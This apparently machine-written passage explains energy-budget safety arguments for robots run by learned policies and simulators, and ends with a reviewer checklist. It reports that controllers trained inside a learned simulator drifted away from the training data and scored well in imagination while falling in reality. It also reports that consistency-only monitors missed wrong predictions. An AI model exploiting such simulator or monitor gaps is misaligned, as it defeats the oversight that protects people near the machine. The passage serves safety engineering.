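Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2021), in *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*, tested this on a pendulum with a step of 0.3. At q = p = 1, where the true energy is 0.96, the uncorrected function should be too high by about 0.13. With corrections up to h², the standard deviation of the difference between the recovered and true energies was at most 0.00052 over the training region. *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (2024) reports similar gains on the Hénon–Heiles system, where three successive corrections reduced the error in the learned coefficients from 0.016 to 0.000029. Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians*,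 found that the correction brought the learned energy closer to the true one when training on noisy observations.

Offen and Ober-Blöbaum also started a Hénon–Heiles trajectory 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ below the escape energy, where the true motion stays bounded. When they used symplectic Euler with the exact H and a step of 0.1, the mass escaped by about time 1,230. With the learned H̄ and the same step, it stayed in the potential well until the run ended at about time 50,000. But its energy varied within a band about 30 times as wide as the initial margin below the escape energy, so energy alone would not have proved that the mass stays in the well.

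These corrections remove only the integrator's error. They can't add friction that the design leaves out or motion that the training data never contained.

### A simulator that almost never predicted falls

Many learned simulators have no energy function. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, from November 2026, examined one for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Controllers trained in the author's rebuilt versions of the simulator almost never fell in the episodes those versions predicted, but fell in every physics episode. The recordings used for training contained no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had none to learn from. Even when the author supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

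This leaves gravitational potential energy out of the energy budget. The robot weighs 57 kg in the physics model, so a 30 cm drop releases about 170 joules. A verifier that relied on the learned simulator would almost never account for that energy.

Training also drove the controllers' imagined states and commands away from the training data, until they lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of a controller that walks. These controllers scored 3.8 to 5.1 in imagination, while a controller trained in the original developers' simulator scored 2.1 and fell in only 10% of the physics episodes. A high score in imagination was therefore a poor guide to safety.

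More data did not solve the problem. The author trained new simulators on six million steps from the physics model, including heavy noise and random motion. The best one predicted the physics more accurately than the developers' simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet a controller that walks in the physics model fell in 39% of episodes inside this new simulator, and in none inside the developers' simulator. The author attributes part of this to data-scaling mistakes and insufficient training. The audit covered one robot with one gait and involved no hardware, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

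Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by the safety they could provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3.

### Linking the model's energy to measured energy

Calibration has to include at least one known force or weight. If we double every mass and every force in a model, all objects move as before, but every energy doubles. Recordings of free motion therefore can't determine the energy in joules, however accurate they are. Engineers can set the energy scale by weighing the parts, testing the springs with a force gauge, or applying a known motor torque and recording the response.

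The next test is whether recorded behaviour lies inside the set that the model predicts. If that set is meant to contain everything that can happen, one reliable recording outside it refutes the model. If the model gives probabilities, the recordings should fall inside its ranges as often as it predicts. The developers' ANYmal simulator failed this test. After 100 steps, or two seconds, only 4.6% of outcomes were within one standard deviation of the prediction, when about 68% should have been. To pass, the ranges would have to be 6.6 times as wide one step ahead and 31 times as wide after 100 steps, so a safety factor based on one-step tests would be much too small for the longer predictions.

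The number of independent recordings limits what such a test can prove. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* uses 3,200 overlapping trajectories from only four independent recordings. Even if all four stayed inside the predicted set, we could only say with 95% confidence that fewer than 53% of runs would leave it. To get that figure below 1%, we would need about 300 independent runs that all stay inside the set. The runs should also come from the agent under test, since another agent may never visit the states where the model is wrong.

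During operation, a monitor can check the energy balance directly. Let E be the energy computed from measured positions and speeds, and W the measured work of the motors since the start. The monitor computes

r = E(now) − E(start) − W

Friction can only make r negative. A clearly positive r means energy came from outside the account, such as from a person's push or an energy store missing from the model. The monitor then stops the agent.

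An alarm that responds only to positive values can miss a wrong mass. Suppose the motors push a 4 kg trolley from rest with 10 N over 0.4 m, supplying 4 joules. If the model lists the mass as 2 kg, the monitor computes only 2 joules of kinetic energy from the measured speed, and the missing 2 joules look like friction. The monitor should therefore also stop the agent when the apparent loss is larger than the known friction can explain.

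The accuracy of the balance depends on how the monitor computes the work. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried to recover the friction of a motor-driven Acrobot from its energy balance in 15 configurations. When they used the power at the start of each step, a clear balance emerged in only two, with friction values wrong by up to 96%. When they averaged the power at the start and end of the step, it emerged in 14, and all the friction values were within 0.33%. Sensor noise also limits the accuracy. For a 4 kg trolley at 1 m/s, a speed error of 0.01 m/s changes the computed energy by 0.04 joules, which is more than a trapped face may absorb.

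Monitors that check only whether a simulator's predictions agree with one another are much weaker. In the ANYmal audit, an alarm that checked whether the predicted motion was physically consistent detected wrong predictions no better than chance. Forcing the predicted joint angles to agree with the predicted joint speeds more than doubled the error. Wrong predictions can agree with one another, so an energy monitor needs real measurements.

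Stopping the agent doesn't always stop the release of energy. Suppose the latch opens and its 5-joule spring pushes the 4 kg trolley from rest. An alarm set at 0.04 joules goes off after about 6 milliseconds, while the spring takes about 100 milliseconds to deliver all its energy. But switching off the motors has no effect on the spring. Unless a brake can engage in time and hold against the spring's force of nearly 100 N, the energy budget should include the full 5 joules.

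## Putting the parts into one safety argument: a worked example

A learned policy controls a robot arm that pushes a 0.5 kg box across a table 0.8 m high for 3 seconds. We want to bound how fast the box can move and how far it can travel in that time, whatever the policy does. To keep the example simple, we assume that the arm's joints all turn about vertical axes, so its links never rise or fall, and that nobody touches the arm or the box.

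Engineers present such an argument as an assurance case, a structured document that connects a safety claim to its evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the building blocks of one framework, Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. They include claims, evidence, arguments that connect the two, side claims that justify the arguments, and defeaters, which record doubts and objections. In our example, the top claim limits the box's speed and travel, the argument is an energy balance, and every line of the energy budget is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

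### The budget

We add up the kinetic energy of the arm and the box and the box's gravitational energy above the floor.

| Line | Energy | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and box start at rest | 0 J | measurement |
| Motors capped at 5 W for 3 s | 15 J | proof, given a measured cap |
| Box falls 0.8 m to the floor | 3.9 J | proof, given a measured mass and height |
| Errors of the integrator, the contact solver and the model | 1 J | assumption |
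| Total | 19.9 J | |

If all the energy ends up in the box, its speed is √(2 × 19.9/0.5) = 8.9 m/s. At that speed it would travel 27 m in 3 seconds.

This claim is sound if each line holds, but the bound is too loose to be useful. The total is about 150 times the energy a trapped hand may absorb under the ISO values. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli calculate average speed limits for a Franka arm that range from 0.22 m/s near a face to 2.2 m/s near a hand that is free to move. The box is lighter than the arm, so its limits differ somewhat, but 8.9 m/s is far above all of them.

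We can lower the distance limit without new evidence, because the motors do not deliver all 15 joules at the start. If the cap holds at every moment, the energy after t seconds is at most 4.9 + 5t joules. Integrating the corresponding speed limit over the 3 seconds gives a distance limit of 21 m instead of 27 m.

### The evidence behind each line

The first line is easy to support. Joint sensors can show that the arm is at rest, and a camera can show that the box is too. If the box were moving undetected at 0.01 m/s, it would have only 0.000025 joules of kinetic energy.

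The second line of our budget depends on the hardware. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, which lists the protective functions in the manufacturer's arms, includes a limit on the quantity we need, joint torque times joint speed, summed over the joints. But the listed tolerance is 10 W, twice our cap. If the motors can exceed their setting by that much, a setting of 5 W permits 15 W, and the line grows from 15 to 45 joules. We therefore need a device with a smaller tolerance and test results to support it.

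The third line is mgh, with the mass measured on a scale and the height with a ruler. An ordinary arm would need another line for its own weight. The moving parts of the Franka arm weigh about 11 kg, so lowering their centre of mass by 10 cm releases about 11 joules. Gravity supplies this energy, so a power limit on the motors does not limit it.

The fourth line is the weakest because nothing supports the figure of 1 joule. The can from the SimuGuard audit gained 2.4 joules in a single step. One such event would raise our speed limit only from 8.9 to 9.2 m/s, but ten would more than double the total energy. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers using Assurance 2.0 can respond to a defeater against a piece of evidence by defeating it, mitigating it, or recording it as a residual doubt that they accept if they deploy the system. Here the engineers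 would first have to split the 1 joule into separate lines, because evidence about the integrator cannot settle a doubt about the contact solver.

### Rules for adding the lines

We can add the lines only if they all limit the same energy, in the same set of states, over the same horizon.

The limits can be combined only if they refer to the same energy. If the integrator's line limits the modified energy H̃, we have to convert it into a limit on H before adding the motors' work. We also can't rely on a quantity's name to tell us what it measures. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* (2026) reviews models that share the mathematical structure of an energy balance but give the Hamiltonian a different meaning. Energy stored in a controller's virtual spring has to be counted at least once, either as stored energy or as later motor work. Omitting it is unsafe, while counting it twice is safe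 but makes the bound looser than necessary.

Each line holds only under the conditions of its proof or test, so the total holds only where all those conditions overlap. Suppose the engineers tested the contact solver with impacts of up to 2 m/s. The budget lets the box reach 8.9 m/s, so the tests don't support the solver's allowance for impacts above 2 m/s. The engineers have to test impacts up to 8.9 m/s or tighten the budget until the box can't exceed 2 m/s.

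Every bound in the argument must cover the same period, here the full 3 seconds. Proofs often limit the error per step or per bounce, so we have to convert these limits. A drift of 10⁻⁹ joules per step adds only 0.000003 joules over 3,000 steps. A solver that adds up to 1% per bounce is harder to bound because the gains compound, and after 100 bounces the energy could be 2.7 times its original value. The argument therefore also needs a limit on the number of bounces.

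Failure rates add up too. Universal Robots gives each safety function a probability of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and tells users to sum the values when they connect a function to other equipment. An argument that needs three such functions can fail at up to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Redundancy lowers the rate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if either of two independent components is enough and each fails at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². This bound doesn't apply to a power cap and an energy monitor that read the same joint sensors, because they are not independent.

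### When passive parts make a passive whole

The motor line counts the energy that enters the arm and the box together. This works only if the contact between them creates no energy. Let the arm push the box with force F while the point of contact moves at speed v. The arm then loses power Fv, the box gains it, and

rate of change of the arm's energy ≤ motor power − Fv

rate of change of the box's energy ≤ Fv

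When we add these lines, Fv cancels. The combined energy grows no faster than the motors supply it, however the policy moves the arm.

The same reasoning works for any number of parts. Engineers call the places where parts exchange power "ports", and a port-Hamiltonian system is a model built from energy stores, losses and ports. As van der Schaft (2024), in *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems*, explains, power-conserving connections between such systems produce another port-Hamiltonian system, whose energy is the sum of the parts' energies. With inputs u and outputs y for one part, and u_c and y_c for the other, *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) writes the condition on the connection as

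yᵀu + y_cᵀu_c = 0

In our example, the outputs are the speeds on the two sides of the contact, and the inputs are the equal and opposite forces. Van der Schaft adds that the system is passive only if its energy has a lower limit. A box above a bottomless pit isn't passive, because it could give out energy forever.

Software can break the condition on the connection even if both parts are passive. Suppose separate programs simulate the arm and the box, and the arm's program computes its energy loss from the box's speed at the start of each step. This creates energy, as it did with the energy tank that relied on measured speeds. With one-millisecond steps, a policy that reverses a 10 N push at every step would create 0.3 joules in 3 seconds while barely moving the box. The remedy is again to compute the work from the actual displacement, in both programs.

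Delays inside the parts are less of a problem. *Delay-dependent passivity and stability of linear port-Hamiltonian systems* (2026) proves that connecting two linear systems with internal delays gives a passive system if each is passive for the given delay. The stored energies add as before. But the proof assumes an instantaneous connection, so it does not cover network delays between the two parts.

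Components that exchange signals instead of forces need a different check. *Modeling of Physical Network Systems* (2015) considers a network of passive systems that respond to one another's outputs through weighted links. The links are balanced if each system's incoming weights sum to the same total as its outgoing weights. In that case the network is passive, and its storage function is the sum of the systems' stored energies. If the links are not balanced, the network may still be passive after we rescale the outputs, but its storage function is then a weighted sum of those energies. This no longer equals the physical energy, so we could not use it in the budget.

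A combined model can also have solutions that the connected systems don't have. *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical* (Kirchhoff, 2026) gives an example. This requires a power-routing structure that changes with the state, and it can't happen with the ordinary differential equations that engineers mostly use, as long as no input feeds directly into an output. A proof about every solution of the combined model would still cover the real ones, but a simulation could follow one of the extra solutions.

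### Tightening the bound

The motors supply three quarters of the total energy, so we start with them. Capping their power at 0.5 W cuts their contribution from 15 to 1.5 joules and the total to 6.4 joules. The box can then reach 5.1 m/s, and most of the remaining energy comes from the fall.

We use friction to deal with the fall. If the coefficient of friction between the box and the table is at least 0.2, the box loses at least 0.98 joules per metre as it slides. If the nearest edge of the table is 0.6 m away, the box loses at least 0.59 joules before reaching it, but with up to 2.5 joules available it can still slide off. Friction alone therefore lowers the speed limit only to 4.8 m/s.

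The last change is a runtime limit. Like the energy tanks described earlier, it measures the work the real motors do while the arm runs, and it switches them off once they have supplied 0.4 joules. That is enough to push the box 15 cm, which takes 0.29 joules even with a friction coefficient of 0.4.

We also have to replace the assumed 1 joule, because under that assumption the box could still reach the edge and hit the floor at 4.4 m/s. The runtime limit helps because it acts on the real machine, so errors in the simulator's integrator and contact solver no longer affect the real box's energy. They still matter for anything we infer from simulated runs, such as whether the arm will finish its task. The only remaining error is in the limit itself. If the switch-off takes 50 milliseconds, the motors can supply another 0.025 joules at 0.5 W. We allow the same amount for errors in the measured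 work, which brings the total to 0.45 joules.

With this much energy, the box can slide at most 0.45/0.98 = 0.46 m, so it can't reach the edge, and we can leave the energy from a fall out of the budget.

| Changes so far | Energy | Top speed | Travel | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 J | 8.9 m/s | 27 m | – |
| Power cap of 0.5 W | 6.4 J | 5.1 m/s | 15 m | tests of the cap at low power |
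| Friction of at least 0.2 | 5.8 J | 4.8 m/s | 14 m | friction tests; proof that the box stays flat |
| Runtime limit of 0.4 J | 0.45 J | 1.3 m/s | 0.46 m | accuracy and delay of the limit; inventory of energy stores |

The final distance no longer depends on the 3 seconds. As long as nobody resets the runtime limit, the box can't slide more than 0.46 m in total.

Under the ISO values, a hand that can recoil may absorb 0.52 joules, so the final budget allows a blunt impact on it from either the arm or the box. The budget does not allow work within reach of a face or where a hand could get trapped, since the limit for a trapped hand is 0.13 joules. Steady pressure still needs a separate force limit.

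The new lines need more evidence than the old ones. For friction, the engineers need to test the whole surface, including dusty and wet patches, and show that the arm can't lift the box. They also have to rule out tumbling, because a tumbling box can move without the friction losses we counted on, and tipping a cube with 10 cm sides over an edge takes only 0.1 joules. The inventory is needed because the runtime limit measures only motor work and would miss energy released by a spring inside the box.

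The runtime limit also depends on the power cap and fails if the cap fails. With the 10 W tolerance from the manufacturer's table, the motors could supply 0.53 joules during the 50-millisecond delay, which is more than the whole budget.

A runtime limit can also check whether the model still fits the machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. During operation, the monitor compares the real system with the model and overrides the controller when the two differ. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that a monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors, but can detect a wrong model only from physical effects that have already happened. The monitor could therefore detect a slippery patch only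 after the box had slid too far on it, so the friction tests are still necessary.

### Assumptions that depend on one another

The tightened argument is circular. We left out the energy of the fall because the box stays on the table. We know it stays there because friction stops it within 0.46 m, but we calculated that distance by assuming the fall adds no energy.

Researchers handle such loops with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. If the components form a chain, we can check them one after another. In a loop, each guarantee supports the assumption behind another, and *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that we cannot simply combine the guarantees.

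Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give a counterexample that shows why. In its simplest part, a component has an input w and an output x that starts at zero and changes at the rate ∛w. If the input stays at zero, so does the output, and the contract holds. Now connect the output to the input, so that x changes at the rate ∛x. The output can stay at zero, but it can also follow

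x = (2t/3)^(3/2)

which starts at zero and reaches 1 after 1.5 seconds. The assumption and the guarantee fail at the same instant, so neither contract is the first to break.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud therefore require a stronger contract for loops. The guarantee must hold at the start and outlast the assumption, either by a short time or through the next jump, such as an impact. An ordinary contract becomes strong if we widen its guarantee by more than the largest possible jump, but the widened guarantee must still satisfy the next component's assumption. For smooth motion, *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) gives another way to establish the strong form. A component meets it if its rates of change have no infinitely steep slopes, as ∛x does at zero, and it remains safe under small disturbances.

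The box meets the stronger requirement. By the first-exit argument from the section on position, we only need to check the last moment before the box would reach the edge. Until then, the box has gained no energy from falling and friction has acted along the whole path, so it has slid at most 0.46 m, which leaves 0.14 m to the edge. In a simulation with one-millisecond steps, the box moves at most 1.3 mm in the next step, so it cannot reach the edge.

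This works because neither the total energy nor the distance jumps upward at an impact, but the box's own energy does. The arm could swing freely, gather 0.45 joules and pass much of it to the box in one strike. A contract written in terms of the box's own energy would need a margin for that jump, and the margin could be as large as the whole budget.

Loops can also occur over time, when safety at each moment depends on safety at the moment before. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* addresses this in SARA shield, a protective system for robot arms. In every control cycle, the shield plans a short movement followed by a complete stop and checks both. If the check succeeds, the arm makes the movement; otherwise, it carries out the stop that the shield approved earlier. An arm that starts safely therefore always has a checked way to stop.

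The shield's guarantee depends on its stated assumptions. Errors and delays in locating the person must have known limits, as must the arm's deviations from its planned path. The guarantee also assumes that no part of the person's body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s and that the person doesn't actively move into a painful contact. The energy limits apply to the arm's links, and stopping the arm doesn't stop a box that is already sliding, so the safety argument would need to cover a loose box separately.

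### A reviewer's checklist

Reviewers who already believe the claim tend to find support for it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends countering this bias by searching systematically for defeaters and recording how the engineers answered each one. The steps that can invalidate the whole argument come first below.

1. **Read the claim.** Check that it names the object, the limit, the horizon and the people it protects, and whether it concerns the simulated box or the real one.
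2. **Draw the boundary.** List everything inside the system and every way energy can enter it, including gravity, springs, batteries and people. Each needs a line or a reason for leaving it out.
3. **Compare the lines.** Confirm that they limit the same energy, in the same states, over the same horizon. Convert every limit per step or per bounce.
4. **Grade the evidence.** Mark each line as proof, measurement or assumption, and check the conditions of each proof. If a line combines several errors, ask the engineers to split it.
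5. **Check the connections.** Wherever two parts or programs exchange energy, confirm that one side's loss equals the other's gain.
6. **Redo the arithmetic with the worst values.** Use the same mass throughout each calculation. If our box weighs 0.45 kg, the fall in the original budget releases less energy, but the speed limit rises from 8.9 to 9.3 m/s.
7. **Trace the loops.** Draw an arrow from each assumption to the line that supports it. If the arrows form a circle, look for a first-exit argument or strong contracts, and check the margin.
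8. **Disable the safeguards one at a time.** *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends emergency stops that still work if the AI model or the network fails. It also treats sensor disagreement, drifting calibration, wear and people entering the workspace as routine test conditions.
9. **Compare the result with a limit on harm.** Use the body part and type of contact that apply, and check force and contact area separately.
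10. **Find out what triggers a new review.** A new object, gripper or software version can invalidate a line. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate part of this work by turning written requirements into formal statements, checking them and adding the results to the assurance case. Measurements such as the friction tests still have to be repeated by hand.

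A reviewer can spot some signs of a broken argument before checking any proof. If the horizon doubles but a budget based on a power cap stays the same, the calculation has left out time. If a heavier object on a high shelf doesn't change the budget, the budget probably leaves out stored energy. A round figure such as our 1 joule is suspicious when nobody can explain where it came from, and more so if the final speed is just below the permitted limit.

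Another warning sign is a "maximum" that comes from simulated runs. If the box never exceeded 1 m/s in 10,000 runs, that result covers only the policies and starting states in those runs. A different policy might time its strikes better and exceed that speed. Two other warning signs are friction that lowers the total but isn't in the list of measurements, and a calculated top speed higher than any at which the engineers tested the contact solver.
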